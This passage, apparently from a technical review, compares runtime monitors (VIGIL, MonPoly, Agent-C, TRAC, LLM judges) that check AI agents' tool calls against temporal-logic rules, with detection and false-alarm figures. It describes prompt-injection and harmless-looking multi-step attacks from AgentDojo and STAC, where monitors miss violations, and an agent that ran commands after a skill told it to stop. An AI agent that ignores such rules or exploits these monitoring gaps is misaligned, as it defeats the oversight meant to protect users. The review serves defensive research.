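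Progression doesn't have this weakness, because even a thousand irrelevant steps leave the formula unchanged. Neither more careful wording nor adding the LTL formula to the prompt reliably helped the models. But the models Alamdari and colleagues list date from 2024 and 2025 and worked without tools. A model that can run code could write a small monitor instead of reasoning through the log, an option the paper leaves to future work.

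VIGIL, a second comparison, computes the verdict differently. It turns a run into a list of facts that record each action, when it occurred, its arguments and its result. A solver then checks whether these facts contradict the rule. Because rules can contain variables, VIGIL can require that the file an agent uses is the same file it checked earlier.

Li and colleagues tested it on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a rule. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, received the full trace. Two earlier systems, AgentSpec and Progent, decide on each call as the agent proposes it.

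| System | Violating runs found, of 72 | Harmless runs flagged, of 80 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 | 89.6% | 95.8% |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 | 90.6% | 66.7% |
| Progent | 40 | 47 | 46.0% | 55.6% |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 | 73.9% | 47.2% |

The judge raised slightly fewer false alarms than VIGIL but missed a third of the violations. On the benchmark AgentDojo, where the violation is usually visible in a single call, their combined scores were nearly equal, at 94.1% and 94.2%. This fits Alamdari and colleagues' finding that judges are particularly weak on order. But VIGIL's recall is probably lower in ordinary use, because Li and colleagues counted a run as violating only if they could identify the responsible events in its trace, and they left out unclear cases.

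They also monitored 216 runs with published skills and confirmed 34 of VIGIL's 44 alerts. One skill, from the software company Databricks, required the agent to stop if the company's command-line program was missing or outdated. The agent's version check failed to confirm a suitable version, but the agent ran the commands anyway.

### Alarms on harmless runs

Kekatos and colleagues measured how often "before" rules raise alarms on harmless work. They replayed recorded logs through MonPoly, a monitor whose language extends temporal logic with variables and time limits. Some of the logs came from AgentDojo, where attackers plant text in emails or web pages to redirect an agent. Others came from STAC, a set of 483 attacks built from tool calls that look harmless individually.

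The five general rules all have the form G(*risky* → O *approved*), where O means "now or earlier". They cover irreversible actions, disabling protections, payments, sending data out, and operating or reconfiguring devices. The rules flagged the harmful final step in 71.8% of the STAC attacks and fired on 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks. They also fired on 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%). At the AgentDojo rates, if one run in a hundred were a successful attack, the rules would raise about 41 false alarms for every correct one.

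The problem is mostly in the logs. In AgentDojo, the agent receives one message at the start and then works alone, so the user never has a chance to approve anything. Because *approved* is always false, the rule reduces to "never do anything risky". The shipping rule would fail in the same way on logs that don't record payments, because every shipment would count as a violation.

Kekatos and colleagues then tried rules that depend on information the logs do contain. The new bank-transfer rule fires only if the payee never appeared in the account data the agent had looked up earlier. The new email rule fires only if the recipient was missing from earlier directory entries.

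| Rule | Successful attacks detected | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All five rules, banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| All five rules, travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Any payment, banking | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Payment to an unknown payee, banking | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Any data sent out, office work | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Email to an unknown recipient, office work | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The more specific rules lose some detections but remove more of the false alarms. These figures are based on few harmless runs, only 25 for banking, so Kekatos and colleagues also pooled runs from all the models in the benchmark. Among 700 harmless banking runs, the payee rule removed 75 false alarms and added none. But a rule that interrupts a quarter of legitimate banking tasks is better suited to selecting runs for human review than to blocking them.

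Approvals are much more common in logs from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policy requires the agent to ask before changing data, than in STAC. The user gave explicit permission before the change in 52.5% of 1,980 τ-bench logs, compared with 0.6% in STAC. Approvals are therefore easy to find when the user has a chance to give them. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many attacks the rules would detect if they took approvals into account.

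### Acting before the harm

A correct verdict is of limited use if it comes after the harmful action. In the AgentDojo replay, an alarm came before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks, only at that call in 17.7%, and never in 29.9%. The early alarms came a median of one call ahead.

According to Ferrando, blocking prevents harm only if every action passes through the monitor before it takes effect and the monitor checks actions one at a time against an up-to-date record. If a check fails or times out, the action must not go ahead. An alarm raised after the shipping tool has run can at best prompt someone to recall the parcel.

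Agent-C meets the timing requirement by checking each tool call while the language model is still producing it. It adds the proposed call to the trace and uses a solver to check whether some continuation could satisfy the rules. This is the bad-prefix test, restricted to runs that end. If the solver finds no such continuation, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another, up to a fixed number of attempts. Its rules can query the shop's database, for example to compare a refund with the original payment method, and these facts don't depend on a language model's reading of the conversation.

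On τ-bench, Agent-C raised the share of behaviour that complied with the policy from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. For models with downloadable weights, the average was 38% without protection, 74% with DynaGuard, which uses a language model as judge, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. Agent-C scores 100% by design, because a call runs only if the solver finds that it satisfies the rules. The value of that score depends on the rules, which the researchers encoded themselves. The share of tasks completed in compliance with the policy also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5, so blocking calls did not prevent the agents from completing tasks.

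The effect of a blocked call depends on what the label *ship* refers to. If it refers to requests, a request made before payment violates the rule permanently even when it is blocked, and a monitor that blocks on every violation will keep blocking shipment after the customer pays. If it refers to completed shipments, a blocked request does not violate the rule, and the same request can succeed later. Ferrando distinguishes a gate, which allows or blocks the current request, from an audit monitor, which may keep a permanent record of the attempt.

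TRAC can also intervene before the agent proposes a forbidden call. At each step, it samples several ways the agent might act over the next three steps and counts how many break a rule. This requires only the agent itself, not a model of the environment. But TRAC samples as if no new input will arrive, so it can't account for the customer's next message. A small sample can also miss a risk. If 10% of continuations break a rule, five samples will include no violation 59% of the time.

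When the estimated risk exceeds a threshold, TRAC responds in one of three ways:

- It draws five outputs and keeps the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It adds what remains of the formula, in English, to the agent's instructions.
- It takes the next output from a copy of the model whose only instruction is to obey the rules.

Alamdari and colleagues ran each method 40 times per environment. For every combination of model and environment, at least one of the three methods reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance. The best method varied, so a team would have to test them on its own agent.

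Other evidence on blocking is less encouraging. The review *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a study of household agents in which monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65%, and a study on τ-bench in which a safeguard stopped 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings of the τ-bench study, however, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without a violation, which conflicts with Agent-C's result on the same benchmark. The review rates the certainty of most of the field's main claims as very low because each rests on one or two studies, so neither result should be taken as typical.

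### Why most rules say "before"

When an agent breaks the shipping rule, one particular call completes the violation, and a monitor can stop that call. The shop presumably also wants every paid order to ship, G(*paid* → F *ship*), but no single call violates this goal. Alamdari and colleagues open their paper with a rule of this kind, that a valid invoice must eventually be paid. TRAC uses the verdicts of LTL3, so it can only report "inconclusive" on this "respond" goal. But a finite log can show a violation of any rule in their truck and cooking tests, which require, for example, one delivery before another or an action within the next four steps.

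Some systems accept "eventually" rules but evaluate them only when the session ends. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, compile LTLf rules into automata and block a call only if it would make a violation permanent. They prove that live monitoring and later evaluation find the same violations when the rule is a safety property and its assumptions about the environment hold. Only the later evaluation reports a missing response as a failure. VIGIL also checks only at the end whether a required response came. Its "until" is weak because, after a trigger, it forbids one action until a second has happened but doesn't require the second to happen.

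Even a timely verdict wouldn't be enough to enforce a rule that requires an action, because blocking an agent can't make it act. Agent-C has a predicate, After, for rules such as "close every file you open". If the model tries to finish with a file still open, Agent-C records that the session ended in error, but it doesn't close the file.

TRAC's reminder is more promising here because it can show the agent what it still has to do. After a payment, what remains of G(*paid* → F *ship*) includes F *ship*. But TRAC sends a reminder only when it predicts a violation within three steps, and no finite number of steps can violate this goal. The designer would have to trigger the reminder another way, such as after a set time without a shipment.

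A time limit would also make the goal itself enforceable in the ordinary way. VIGIL can require a response within a given number of events, and MonPoly can measure limits in hours. Kekatos and colleagues tested such limits on logs they wrote themselves, because none of the three benchmarks they examined for this purpose records when events happened. The same data export was allowed 12 hours after the user consented but counted as a violation 48 hours after.
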